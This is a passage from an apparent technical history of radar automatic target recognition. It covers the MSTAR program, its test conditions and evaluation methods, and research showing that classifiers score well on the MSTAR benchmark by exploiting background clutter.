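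The loop can become very slow. Ten vehicle types, 36 orientations and three sets of equipment give 1,080 hypotheses for every chip, and trying them all at one second per prediction would take 18 minutes. In *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*, Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998) therefore treated Search as critical to the whole system, since it had to find the right hypothesis without testing most of the others.

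Prediction reduced the need for measured images in training but not in testing. A model of a T-72 may leave out a bracket that reflects radar strongly, and only a measured image of a real tank would reveal the mistake.

### The flights

The program's first two data collections took place in September 1995 and November 1996. Wise and colleagues place the first near Huntsville, Alabama, and the second at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida. In both, a Sandia National Laboratories radar imaged vehicles at a resolution of one foot. The program collected more images in May 1997, but those the Air Force later released to the public come from the first two collections.

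Those public images include 17,096 target chips of 23 objects. Eleven of the objects are T-72 tanks and three are BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles. The other nine are each of a different type, and they include a bulldozer, a truck and Slicy, a test object built from simple shapes. Slicy accounts for 2,539 chips. Without the bulldozer, the truck and Slicy, 13,411 chips of military vehicles remain.

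### Extended operating conditions

Extended operating conditions are test conditions deliberately made different from the training conditions. The program chose them to reflect those on a battlefield, and each changes the radar image differently.

The depression angle changes the shape of the radar shadow. An object of height h on flat ground casts a shadow of length h / tan(d), where d is the depression angle. For a tank 2.2 meters high, the shadow is 8.2 meters long at 15 degrees, 3.8 meters at 30 degrees and 2.2 meters at 45 degrees. A recognizer that has learned the long shadow relies on a feature that is absent at steeper angles. The image also changes with the squint angle, which is how far the radar looks forward or backward from a line at right angles to its flight path.

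Turning the vehicle changes its outline in a radar image, as it would in a photograph, but it also changes the speckle, a pattern of bright and dark spots. When two surfaces lie within the same one-foot cell of the image, their echoes combine. The cell looks bright if the waves arrive in step and dark if they arrive out of step and cancel. MSTAR's radar had a wavelength of about 3 cm. For two reflectors 30 cm apart, side by side as the radar sees them, a turn of about 1.5 degrees changes the difference between their round-trip paths by half a wavelength, which is enough to turn a bright cell dark. Dudgeon therefore warned that a turn of a few degrees could leave the vehicle's shape almost the same but produce a very different pattern of spots.

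Articulation means movement of the vehicle's parts, such as a turret, gun or hatch. Configuration means the equipment attached to the vehicle, such as fuel drums, tow cables, toolboxes or reactive armor (explosive blocks that help protect a tank from warheads). Some of these changes happen in ordinary use, while others may be an enemy's attempt to disguise the vehicle.

Vehicles of one type also differ from each other, in their production version as well as in their dents and repairs.

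If a wall hides one end of a vehicle from the radar, the vehicle's measured length will be wrong even though the visible end still looks normal. In layover, the echo from the top of a tall object returns before the echo from its base, so the top appears too close to the radar. The image of a tree can therefore overlap the image of a tank in front of it. New surroundings can change a vehicle's image even when nothing covers it, because radar waves can bounce between the vehicle and the ground.

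The public images from the first two collections cover some of these changes much better than others.

| Changed condition | Coverage in the public images |
|---|---|
| Depression angle | Most vehicles at 15 and 17 degrees only; four also at 30 and 45 |
| Moved parts | One T-72, one BRDM-2 scout car and one ZSU-23/4 antiaircraft vehicle |
| Fuel drums | Five T-72s and one T-62 tank |
| Reactive armor | One T-72 |
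| Different version | Eight T-72s |
| Different individual vehicles | Eleven T-72s, three BMP-2s, one of every other type |
| Partial concealment | None listed |
| Surroundings | Two sites, with separate clutter scenes from Alabama only |

Some conditions also changed together. The only T-72 with reactive armor also had fuel drums and was a different version from the standard tanks. If a recognizer fails on it, a tester cannot tell from these images whether the armor caused the failure. The radar imaged the three vehicles with their parts moved only at depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees, and in different scenes from those where their parts were in the normal position. Even at the same depression angle, a tester cannot separate the effect of the turned turret from that of the new ground.

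### Too many combinations to test

A modest test plan might include 10 vehicle types, 36 viewing directions, 4 depression angles, 3 configurations and 5 backgrounds. That makes 10 × 36 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 21,600 combinations. The public data contains 17,096 target chips, which is less than one image per combination.

One image per case would also prove little, because showing a failure rate below 1% takes 300 trials per case, or 6.48 million images in all. Adding three more conditions, such as hatch open or shut, turret forward or turned, and vehicle clear or partly hidden, would multiply the number of cases by eight, to 172,800.

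Newer collections are broader but have the same problem. *NUDT4MSTAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a radar data set with 40 vehicle types in five scenes. With 36 viewing directions, that makes 7,200 combinations, not counting changes in depression angle or equipment.

Testers don't need to test every combination of conditions if they know how the conditions interact. The usual shortcut was to start from a standard condition and change one thing at a time. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001), an Air Force thesis that Timothy Ross sponsored, criticized this shortcut because it missed the effects of changing several conditions at once.

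Suppose a hypothetical recognizer detects 95% of tanks in the open, 80% under camouflage and 80% behind a revetment, which is a protective bank of earth. If each change lowers detection by 15 percentage points regardless of the other, the recognizer will detect 65% of tanks that are both camouflaged and behind a revetment.

Another reasonable rule is that each change multiplies the odds of detection by a fixed amount. A detection rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1, so each change multiplies the odds by 4/19. With both changes, the odds are 19 × (4/19)², or about 0.84 to 1, which is a detection rate of 46%. The two rules fit the three single tests equally well, but their predictions for the combination differ by 19 percentage points. Choosing between them requires testing camouflage and a revetment together.

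Higdon recommended factorial tests, which deliberately include such combinations. Three conditions that are each present or absent make eight cases. A tester who can run only four could test each condition alone and then all three together. Each condition would then be present in two tests and absent from two, which makes the averages easy to compare. But this smaller design cannot distinguish an effect of camouflage from an interaction between the other two conditions, so the tester has to assume that the interaction is small.

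Higdon also recommended logistic regression, which estimates how much each condition changes the odds of success. On simulated scores, his methods gave more accurate answers than the existing ones. But he generated those scores with a logistic formula, which gave logistic regression an advantage it might not have with a real recognizer. The argument for testing combinations does not depend on how he generated the scores.

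### How the evaluators divided the problem

Ross and his colleagues began planning the evaluations while contractors were still building the recognizer. Their 1995 report sorted everything that affects an image into three groups. Class factors are what the system is meant to determine, such as the vehicle's type and orientation. Known factors, such as the depression angle, affect the image but are available to the system in advance. Noise factors, such as electrical noise in the sensor and dents in the vehicle, are unknown, and the system is not meant to determine them.

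A good feature changes a lot when a class factor changes and very little when a noise factor changes. It can also change a lot with known factors, as long as Predict can calculate the change. Ross and colleagues proposed measuring sensitivity as the change in a feature divided by the change in the factor that caused it. They added that measurement accuracy matters, because the exact length of a vehicle may separate two types very well, but a length that could be off by 20 feet in either direction would not.

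The groups can change during a single search. At first, the system may only have to determine whether an object is a tank, and the exact orientation is a nuisance. Once it has narrowed the choice to a few models, it also has to determine the orientation. A feature that was too sensitive for the first stage may be suitable for the second.

The team also had to decide what it meant for a feature to be wrong. Testers can compare the length that Extract reports with the vehicle's true length, but the texture of a radar image has no equally clear true value. One proposal was to define such a feature as whatever Extract produced. Extract could then never make an error, and any mismatch would count against Predict. Ross and colleagues preferred to use true values where they existed and this definition where they did not.

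This choice affects what an evaluation can diagnose. If the whole system calls a T-72 a T-62, its final score shows only one error. Measuring the modules separately may show that Extract found the right length and Predict had the wrong one, so the engineers know which module to repair. It may also show that both modules worked well on their own but used incompatible definitions.

Two years later, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) set out a broader vocabulary for whole systems in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*. The paper listed accuracy, robustness, extensibility and utility as four aspects of performance. These terms encouraged testers to state how the test images related to the training images and to the conditions the models could represent.

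A recognizer might be trained only on images of tanks with forward-facing turrets. Its accuracy is how well it scores on new images of the same kind. Its robustness is how well it performs when the turrets turn or something else differs from the training conditions. Its extensibility is whether its models let it handle new conditions without another full collection of training images. Its utility is its value in the job someone wants it to do, where several conditions may change at once. A single recognition rate cannot measure all four, and a high rate on familiar images shows only accuracy.

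The same paper listed three kinds of cost: efficiency, scalability and synthetic trainability, meaning how well developers can train the system with simulated data. The 1995 report had already suggested ways to measure some of this. When a team adds a new target, evaluators can record the software changes, hours of work and amount of new data, then check how well the modified system performs. These factors matter particularly for MSTAR because its main promised advantage over a library of stored pictures was that it would adapt more easily to new situations.

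### Builders and evaluators

Wright Laboratory had one team to develop algorithms and another to evaluate their performance. Contractors would test their own work, and the government would run independent evaluations. The division was not complete, because Ross and colleagues expected the developers to do much of the analysis used to choose features. For that analysis, the evaluation team might only make spot checks, resolve conflicting results and run the tests that most needed independence.

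Self-evaluation lets developers see quickly whether a change has helped, but it becomes misleading when they keep choosing whichever version scores best on the same images. Suppose a contractor tests 20 versions on the same 100 independent images, and each version would recognize 80% of vehicles in the long run. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average by chance.

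Sequestered data no longer prevent this if evaluators repeatedly report scores on the same images, because developers can use those scores to tune their systems. A program with regular evaluations therefore needs new images as well as a separate evaluation team.

MSTAR's evaluators were independent of the contractors, so they had less reason than a contractor to favor a particular algorithm. But they belonged to the laboratory that managed the program, and that laboratory had an interest in the program's success. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) reviewed three years of regular independent evaluations. It reported that the program had gained a more mature understanding of what independence required, and that the work had exposed problems in how the scores were defined.

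### How much the vehicles varied

The clearest evidence that changed conditions mattered came from simpler recognizers. Worrell, Parker and Bryant studied a classifier that chooses the stored template with the smallest mean squared error, which is the average squared difference in brightness between the template and the image across all pixels.

Squaring gives large local differences more weight, so a small but bright piece of equipment can outweigh slight differences across the rest of the tank. If a fuel drum adds 10 units of brightness to one pixel, that pixel contributes 100 to the sum, as much as a hundred pixels that each differ by one unit.

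The researchers had trained the classifier on some variants of a vehicle and tested it on others. The variants of certain types differed so much that the classifier had difficulty recognizing them. Templates that combined several variants helped it identify the type and estimate the orientation more accurately. Worrell and colleagues then extended the work to other changed conditions. Their 1997 findings supported MSTAR's decision to include different individual vehicles in its tests. Because the classifier used stored templates, the findings did not show that predicted signatures would solve the problem.

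Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues (1999) reported in *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit* that the problem for MSTAR's own recognizer had grown to include 30 target types at any squint or depression angle. The vehicles could have their parts in different positions, carry different equipment, stand behind revetments or have up to 30% of their surface blocked from view. This was a much broader task than matching three vehicles to stored templates. These were the conditions the engineers were working on, and they don't show how often the system gave the right answer.

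Outside researchers cannot repeat that test with the public images. The public set has only 11 types, while the test had 30, and it lists no partly hidden vehicles. Researchers can use it to compare recognizers under a few changed conditions, as many later studies did. A high score on the public set is not a substitute for a published score of MSTAR's full system on the program's harder problem.

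### Predicting performance without a test

Testers could not collect every combination, but perhaps they could calculate how well a recognizer would do in the ones they had missed. In 1998, Dudgeon reviewed attempts to do this for SAR. Most were attempts to calculate the best performance any algorithm could achieve with a given sensor, rather than the score of a particular program.

Such a limit would have helped people decide what to buy. If two vehicles look identical on radar, better software cannot separate them, and the money should go toward a better sensor. If current software performs far below the limit, more work may improve it. Designers could also estimate how much a second look from another angle would improve recognition before building an aircraft to take it.

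The Bayesian approach begins with p(s | x), the probability that a vehicle of type x would produce the sensor data s. It combines this with p(x), the probability of encountering that type in the first place:

p(x | s) = p(s | x) p(x) / Σ p(s | y) p(y)

The sum in the denominator covers every type y. The result is the probability of each type given the data, and an ideal recognizer chooses the most probable type. If the data also depend on orientation, the calculation averages over all orientations, weighting each by how common it is.

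Even the ideal recognizer makes mistakes when different vehicles can produce the same data. Its error rate, called the Bayes error, is the lowest that any algorithm can achieve using only that data. Suppose two equally common vehicles differ in one measurement, which follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation for each. The Bayes error is 16% if the averages are two standard deviations apart and 2.3% if they are four apart.

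The right curves are hard to find. Researchers often used bell curves because the mathematics was easier, but real clutter contains more extremely bright objects than a bell curve predicts. The resulting error can be large, and someone who checked only ordinary patches of grass could miss it. With a threshold four standard deviations above the average, a bell curve predicts about 32 false alarms in a million cells. A double exponential distribution with the same average and standard deviation, but more extreme values, predicts about 1,750.

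A radar image also contains far too many measurements for researchers to estimate their joint distribution directly. Dudgeon cited a warning that this becomes difficult above five dimensions and futile above 20, unless researchers already know the general form of the distribution. The smallest MSTAR target chips are 54 by 54 pixels, or 2,916 brightness values. Reducing these to a few features makes estimation possible but may discard the detail that distinguishes two vehicles.

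To simplify the problem, researchers often assumed that pieces of evidence were independent. Suppose a tank and a truck start out equally likely, and a bright corner makes the tank nine times more likely than the truck, a probability of 90%. A second, independent clue of equal strength would raise the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the second clue is just another measurement of the same corner, the probability should stay at 90%, but assuming independence would still raise it to 99%.

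The calculation also needs assumptions about the enemy. Researchers who didn't know where a tank's gun would point usually assumed that every direction was equally likely. Dudgeon pointed out that crews have reasons to favor some directions, such as straight ahead or slightly to one side so that the driver can open the hatch. A forecast that assumes random directions could therefore be wrong for real tanks even if its mathematics is correct.

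More data do not completely remove this difficulty. For any finite training set, there can be a distribution so complicated that the data give a very poor estimate of its Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. Without further assumptions, the training images cannot establish how much error is unavoidable, and the only lower limit an estimator can guarantee is zero.

William Irving and Robert Washburn's work for MSTAR showed that assumptions about clutter could make a forecast inaccurate. They compared their theoretical limits with the results of Lincoln Laboratory's recognizer on 56 square km of radar images from Stockbridge, New York. The limits were loose because the clutter model did not capture the scene's mixture of tree lines, shadows and man-made objects.

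A related study by Irving, Washburn and Eric Grimson was more useful. They calculated how well a detector could do if it used only the positions of bright peaks, and concluded that it could not find 90% of targets with just 0.001 false alarms per square km. Dudgeon considered their clutter model too optimistic, but that strengthens their conclusion, because a detector that could not meet the goal with unrealistically easy clutter would not meet it with harder clutter. The same model would have been much weaker evidence that a detector could meet the goal.

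The other main approach came from information theory. It treats the target's type as a message, the sensor as a noisy channel and the recognizer as a receiver. The uncertainty about the type before seeing the sensor data is the entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits. For ten equally likely vehicle types, H is about 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which the sensor data reduce that uncertainty.

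If the data provide only 2 bits, 1.32 bits of uncertainty remain, and Fano's inequality then implies that any recognizer must be wrong at least 19% of the time. Engineers can also look for where information is lost. The vehicles may be too similar, the sensor may blur the differences, or the software may fail to use what the sensor recorded.

This approach needs the same probabilities as the Bayesian one, so it has many of the same weaknesses. In a test on 1,512 radar measurements of three aircraft, Fred Garber and Ed Zelnio found that their predicted error rates were quite optimistic. Scott Briles tested another method on 15 radar profiles, from three targets in five positions each, with 13 levels of artificial noise. That was a reasonable check of the mathematics, but artificial noise does not represent a turned turret or a tank behind a wall.

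If forecasters use the vehicle models in a recognizer like MSTAR to predict how new equipment will affect its performance, an error in those models can affect both the recognizer and the forecast. The two may then agree closely and both be wrong, so measured images are still needed to check them.

Dudgeon recommended a standard series of problems, from simple fields to complicated scenes, so that researchers could see where their forecasts began to fail. He also called for better descriptions of backgrounds and confusers (objects easily mistaken for targets), since most work had concentrated on the targets. Running a recognizer on more images was easier but might give little insight into situations missing from those images.

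Researchers kept looking for better ways to predict performance. *Performance prediction of quantized SAR ATR algorithms* called it intractable to sample the changing conditions fully, and predicted the effect of noise by assuming that each algorithm's score followed a bell curve. In *ATR performance modeling concepts*, Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016) wrote that many performance models existed, but rarely one that suited a particular need. A model built for one sensor and recognizer may not apply to another.

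Others worked on choosing better samples. In *Operating condition sampling strategies*, Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested how recognition changed when training and test images differed in viewing direction and depression angle. Those are among the easier conditions to sample, because an aircraft can fly past the same vehicle again at another angle. Sampling the equipment an enemy might attach to a tank is harder, because it requires either access to such tanks or a good guess about what the enemy will do.

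## The MSTAR public images and scores earned from the background

Researchers outside the MSTAR program worked with the images that the Air Force released to the public, which did not cover all 30 of the program's vehicle types. Most used only some of those images. The usual test covers ten types. Developers train a recognizer on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Wise and colleagues reported that by early 2004 the Air Force had a list of 150 papers that used the public data. Neural networks, programs that learn their own features from labeled examples, now correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of the test images.

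The test images show the same 14 vehicles as the training images, from a slightly different angle. The total of 14 is inferred from the image counts that Wise and colleagues give for each vehicle, which match the benchmark's totals exactly if it contains three BMP-2s, three T-72s and one vehicle of each of the other eight types. For those eight types, the software therefore only has to recognize one particular vehicle that the training images show from all sides. The change in angle lengthens the shadow of a tank 2.2 meters high from 7.2 to 8.2 meters.

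The ten-type test also contains nothing that a recognizer should reject. The public release includes 100 clutter scenes, from which a prescreener picked out 1,160 chips of target-like objects, such as trees, fence corners and small buildings, but the test uses none of them. It includes a bulldozer and a truck, which Wise and colleagues treated as confusers in their own tests, but here the recognizer has to name them as two more types rather than reject them. A score of 99% therefore gives no information about false alarms.

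### Rules for a fair test

The people who released the data meant it to be used for more than the standard test. In 1998, Ross, Worrell and colleagues published *Standard SAR ATR evaluation experiments using the MSTAR public release data set*, which described tests under extended operating conditions as well as the standard test at 17 and 15 degrees. It also offered general principles drawn from the Air Force's experience of evaluating MSTAR's own recognizer. The field adopted the standard test, which is the easiest, as its main benchmark.

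In November 2000, the Defense Department's science and technology office tried to set firmer rules by asking the ATR Working Group, a body of specialists, to write guidelines for "problem sets". Each set was to combine images of targets and clutter with ground truth, required experiments and a standard scoring method. Developers would get one portion to train on and another to test their own work. The government would withhold a third portion and use it to judge the state of the art and decide whether a recognizer was ready to move toward military use. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001) lists the first department-wide problem sets among the accomplishments of fiscal year 2001, when the whole ATR program cost about $7.5 million.

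None of the public MSTAR images are withheld from developers, so they can tune their software to the test. A rise in accuracy from 99.1% to 99.3%, about six more correct answers out of 3,203, may come entirely from this tuning.

Wise and colleagues built their own problem set, AdaptSAPS, from the same public images. They told users not to exploit the site, time or coordinates recorded in the image files, but assumed that it made no significant difference whether an image came from the Alabama or the Florida collection. All the clutter came from Alabama, while many of the targets came from Florida. Even without the coordinates, a recognizer could learn from the images what the Florida ground looked like and use that to rule out clutter without examining the vehicle.

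### Scores without a vehicle

In 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach found in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* that several recognition methods reached high MSTAR scores partly by exploiting the clutter around the vehicles. Schumacher and Schiller reported the same problem in 2005.

The clutter helped because the training and test images of each vehicle showed the same patch of ground. A clump of grass two meters behind a tank at 17 degrees was still two meters behind it at 15 degrees, and produced a similar pattern of bright and dark spots. Most test images therefore had a close match in the training set, taken from nearly the same direction. As long as different types of vehicle stood on different patches, a classifier could recognize the patch and name the vehicle that stood on it. The ground was a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in the collected data but is not a property of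 the target.

Schumacher and Rosenbach also compared their MSTAR results with results on a data set from QinetiQ, a British defense company. A second collection is a useful check because a tuft of grass that appears beside one type of vehicle at one site is unlikely to appear beside the same type at another. Schumacher and his co-authors warned against using MSTAR scores to predict performance in real conditions.

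Researchers kept rediscovering the problem. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, noted that some methods had scored well on MSTAR even with the targets hidden. They made an alternative dataset by rotating 1.7-meter model tanks on a turntable in front of a radar. This removed the surrounding field but also most of the variety, since the 1,480 images show four variants of only two tanks, the T-64 and the T-72. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on only the background clutter in MSTAR images, and it still scored over 40%.

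In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) still called the background a "previously overlooked issue", 19 years after Schumacher and Rosenbach's paper. They trained two networks on MSTAR images cropped to four sizes and found that accuracy fell as the crop included more ground. They argued from this that background features cannot help recognition. However, all four crops kept the vehicle, so the comparison could not show what a network could do with the ground alone. The 2004 paper had already shown that the ground could help in the sense of raising the score on this benchmark.

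### What a network can use and what it does use

The most thorough recent test is *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). Shaya took ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network already trained on ordinary photographs, and trained it separately on whole images, on images with a central square blanked out, and on images with only a central square left visible. Each result is the average of three runs from different random starting points.

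The network scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network identified the missing vehicle's type 73.3% of the time. A much smaller network, trained from scratch, scored 61.8% with the same frame and 39.9% with a frame 8 pixels wide.

Shaya compares these figures with a chance level of 10%, which makes the result look slightly better than it is because the types are not equally common. A program that labeled every image "BMP-2" would score 18%. One that distinguished Alabama from Florida and always chose the most common type at that site would score 27%. The network's 73.3% is far above both, so it must have learned differences between patches of ground within a site. Exact alignment can't explain the result, because Shaya randomly shifted the images by up to 8 pixels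 during training.

Most of the information must have come from the ground, though shadows might have helped identify some vehicles. At 15 degrees, a tank's shadow is longer than the tank, and a 64-pixel square may leave the end of it visible. But enlarging the square to 96 pixels, which covers most of such a shadow, lowered the score only from 74.9% to 73.3%.

These experiments measure what a network can learn from the background alone. Finding out what a network trained on whole images relies on takes a different test, in which the tester trains it normally and then alters the test images. Shaya cites a 2021 experiment by Belloni and others in which removing the ground from the test images cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and removing the vehicle cut it to 27%. Part of each drop may have come from the blank areas, which were not in the training images. Another study avoided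 blank areas by replacing the ground around each vehicle with different ground, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Normally trained networks therefore use the ground even when the vehicle is visible.

The networks may still be able to recognize vehicles. When Shaya trained the network on only the central 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 98.5%, almost as high as on whole images. Dong and colleagues put a typical MSTAR vehicle at about 40 by 40 pixels, which would fill 39% of that square and leave the rest to shadow and nearby ground. Even so, the vehicle probably carries enough information for a high score on these 14 vehicles. But two networks can both score 99%, one by using the tanks and the other largely by using the grass, and nobody can tell from the score which is which.

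### A newer collection and a change of scene

ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues introduced as *NUDT4MSTAR*, is a larger and more varied data set than MSTAR. It covers 40 vehicle types, with civilian cars, vans, buses and trucks imaged at four depression angles in five scenes. Its makers contrasted it with MSTAR's single grass field. Shaya used 97,375 of its images.

The collection's standard test randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing, which encourages the same shortcut. Shaya observed that two images of one car from neighboring directions are near-duplicates. They also show the same ground, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

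The collection has a second, harder test, in which developers train on images from sandstone and bare soil and test on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Shaya ran both tests with a blank square of 80 by 80 pixels over each vehicle. Since vehicles are not always in the middle of these images, Shaya also trained a network on the position of the square alone, to check whether it gave away the vehicle's type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The column for familiar scenes comes from sandstone and bare soil images that Shaya held back from training.

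| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Position of the square only | not tested | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Chance | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the random split, a network that saw only the ground around a blanked-out vehicle picked the correct type out of 40 nearly two-thirds of the time. In new scenes, it scored barely higher than the position of the blank square alone could produce. Networks in those scenes also scored 8 percentage points higher when they were trained and tested on vehicles alone than when the images included the ground.

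Those 8 points are a small part of the loss. Between familiar and new scenes, accuracy fell by 74 points on whole images and by 64 with the surroundings blanked out, so something other than the visible surroundings must account for most of the failure. Some ground remained inside the square, where a median vehicle, with a box of 45 by 45 pixels, covers about a third of the area. The vehicle's own image can also change with the surface it stands on. And the training images came from only two scenes, one of which had only 11 of the 40 types. Shaya's experiment does not separate the effects of these factors, but it does show that cropping out the background would not have produced a recognizer fit to use in a new place.

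Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images instead of photographs. Researchers had hoped such training would teach a network more about radar targets. On whole MSTAR images, SARATR-X scored 99.1%, the same as ConvNeXt. With the vehicles removed, it scored 79.2%, about 6 points higher than ConvNeXt, and on ATRNet-STAR 4 points higher. In new scenes, it scored only 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on vehicles alone.

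SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images, and most of a radar image is ground. That could explain why it was better at extracting information from the ground, though Shaya did not test this. Its poor score in new scenes is weaker evidence against pretraining on radar images, because ATRNet-STAR had reported SARATR-X slightly ahead of ConvNeXt there, at 19.5% against 16.5%. Which network scores higher seems to depend on how the researchers train it. Neither set of results suggests that pretraining on radar images solves the problem of recognising targets in new scenes.

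Shaya recommends that every paper report the scores for background only and vehicle only next to the main result, along with the size of the blanked area. These controls take only two extra training runs and would have exposed the MSTAR problem at any time since the 1990s, but they catch only the cue that the tester thought to remove. For example, if the only T-62 in the dataset had a dent, a classifier could learn to recognize the dent, and blanking out the background would not reveal this. Testers would need images of a second T-62.

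### Missing angles and missing vehicles

A recognizer in the field will also have to identify vehicles at depression angles missing from its training images. Earlier comparisons often did not separate the effect of adding an angle from the effect of adding more images. Shaya avoided this by training the network on 230 images of each vehicle type in every experiment, whether they came from one angle or three, and then tested it at the angles left out.

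Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Adding training angles further from the test angle did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% when tested at 45 degrees. Training at both 15 and 30 degrees lowered that to 63.9%, because half the images now came from the less useful angle. The extra angles might have helped if the total number of training images had been larger.

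Scores varied widely around the averages. A network trained at 45 degrees scored 41.6% at 60 degrees but 47.4% at 15 degrees, although 15 is twice as far from 45. Shaya suggested that shadows, layover and the strongest reflections all change fastest at steep angles, but shadow length changes fastest at shallow ones. The shadow of a vehicle 2.2 meters high shrinks by 4.4 meters between 15 and 30 degrees, and by only 0.9 meters between 45 and 60. Layover, the displacement of a tall object's top toward the radar, grows faster at steep angles. For the same vehicle, it increases by 0.7 meters over the first interval and 1.6 meters over the second. Layover may therefore be the better explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect in these images.

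Shaya's last experiment imitated a reference library with a few gaps. The network had images of 30 types at both a shallow and a steep angle, and of the other 10 types at the shallow angle only. It recognized those 10 types less accurately than when it had no steep images of any type.

| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the 10 missing types when the other 30 had them | Missing types labeled as one of the 30 |
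|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The network had apparently learned that any image that looked as if it was taken at 60 degrees must show one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. The angle had become a shortcut, just as the ground had. In the hardest case, when the network misidentified a type it had not seen at 60 degrees, it chose one of those 30 more than 98% of the time. It identified the 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so a user who tested it on those vehicles would have seen little sign of the problem.

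A military library is likely to have gaps for the vehicles that are hardest to borrow and photograph, which tend to be the enemy's. Shaya warns that such a gap leads to a confident wrong answer. The experiment supports the claim that the answer will be wrong, but not yet that the network will be confident in it, because Shaya reported the network's labels without its confidence scores. The network also had no option to answer "unknown". Shaya's proposed remedy requires neither confidence scores nor an "unknown" option. The radar operator always knows the depression angle, so the software can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image of each vehicle type and pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large.

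### The story of the tanks and the weather

People in artificial intelligence have long told a story about a failure of this kind. In the version in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), the Army trained an early neural network to detect tanks partly hidden among trees. The network did well, even on photographs held out of the training set. Then the researchers took more pictures in the same woods, and the network could not tell which ones contained tanks. Eventually someone noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

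Dreyfus and Dreyfus called this a legend, and nobody has found a report of the experiment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects about twenty versions, which disagree on almost everything. Some place the story in the 1960s, others in the 1980s or during the Gulf War of 1991. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, in others under clouds. In a version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the photographs differed because the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather.

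The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a possible origin of the story in an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks in pictures. Afterwards, he stood up and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked this. In the essay's reconstruction, people repeated his suggestion until it was treated as fact and the story had gained an Army demonstration.

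The essay also proposes that the talk described work at the electronics company Philco, where Laveen Kanal and his colleagues built a tank recognizer for aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The Philco team's processing removed overall brightness from the photographs, which would have made Fredkin's shortcut very hard to use. Fredkin did not name the speaker, so the connection with Philco is a guess.

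Unlike the legend, the MSTAR case has named researchers, measured scores and public images on which anyone can repeat the test. The fault is also harder to notice. The network in the legend had learned only the weather, so a fresh set of photographs exposed the fault at once. A network trained on MSTAR can learn both the vehicle and the ground, and because the standard test images show the same ground as the training images, the standard test does not expose the fault.

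According to the essay, a modern network is unlikely to fail as the one in the story did, because engineers now standardize brightness, randomly shift and flip the training images, and start from networks already trained on a million varied photographs. Shaya did all of this, and the network still scored 73.3% from the background alone. Those precautions remove a brightness cue, but not the pattern of a particular patch of grass. The essay also recommends heat maps that mark which parts of an image influenced the answer, which did work on MSTAR. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing used them on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten types.

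The essay's best argument is that large modern collections draw on so many photographers, places and cameras that no single shortcut works for long. That is reasonable for pictures of everyday subjects such as cats, but a military collection usually consists of a few borrowed or captured vehicles, parked at one or two test ranges for a few weeks of flights.

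## Simulated radar images and adaptation after deployment

Developers who cannot collect enough radar images of enemy vehicles can simulate the missing images with computer models, or they can deploy a poorly prepared recognizer and let it learn in use. The Air Force published a test for each approach. SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, 2019) tests recognizers trained on simulated images, and AdaptSAPS (2003) tests recognizers that keep learning after deployment.

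### From a vehicle model to a radar image

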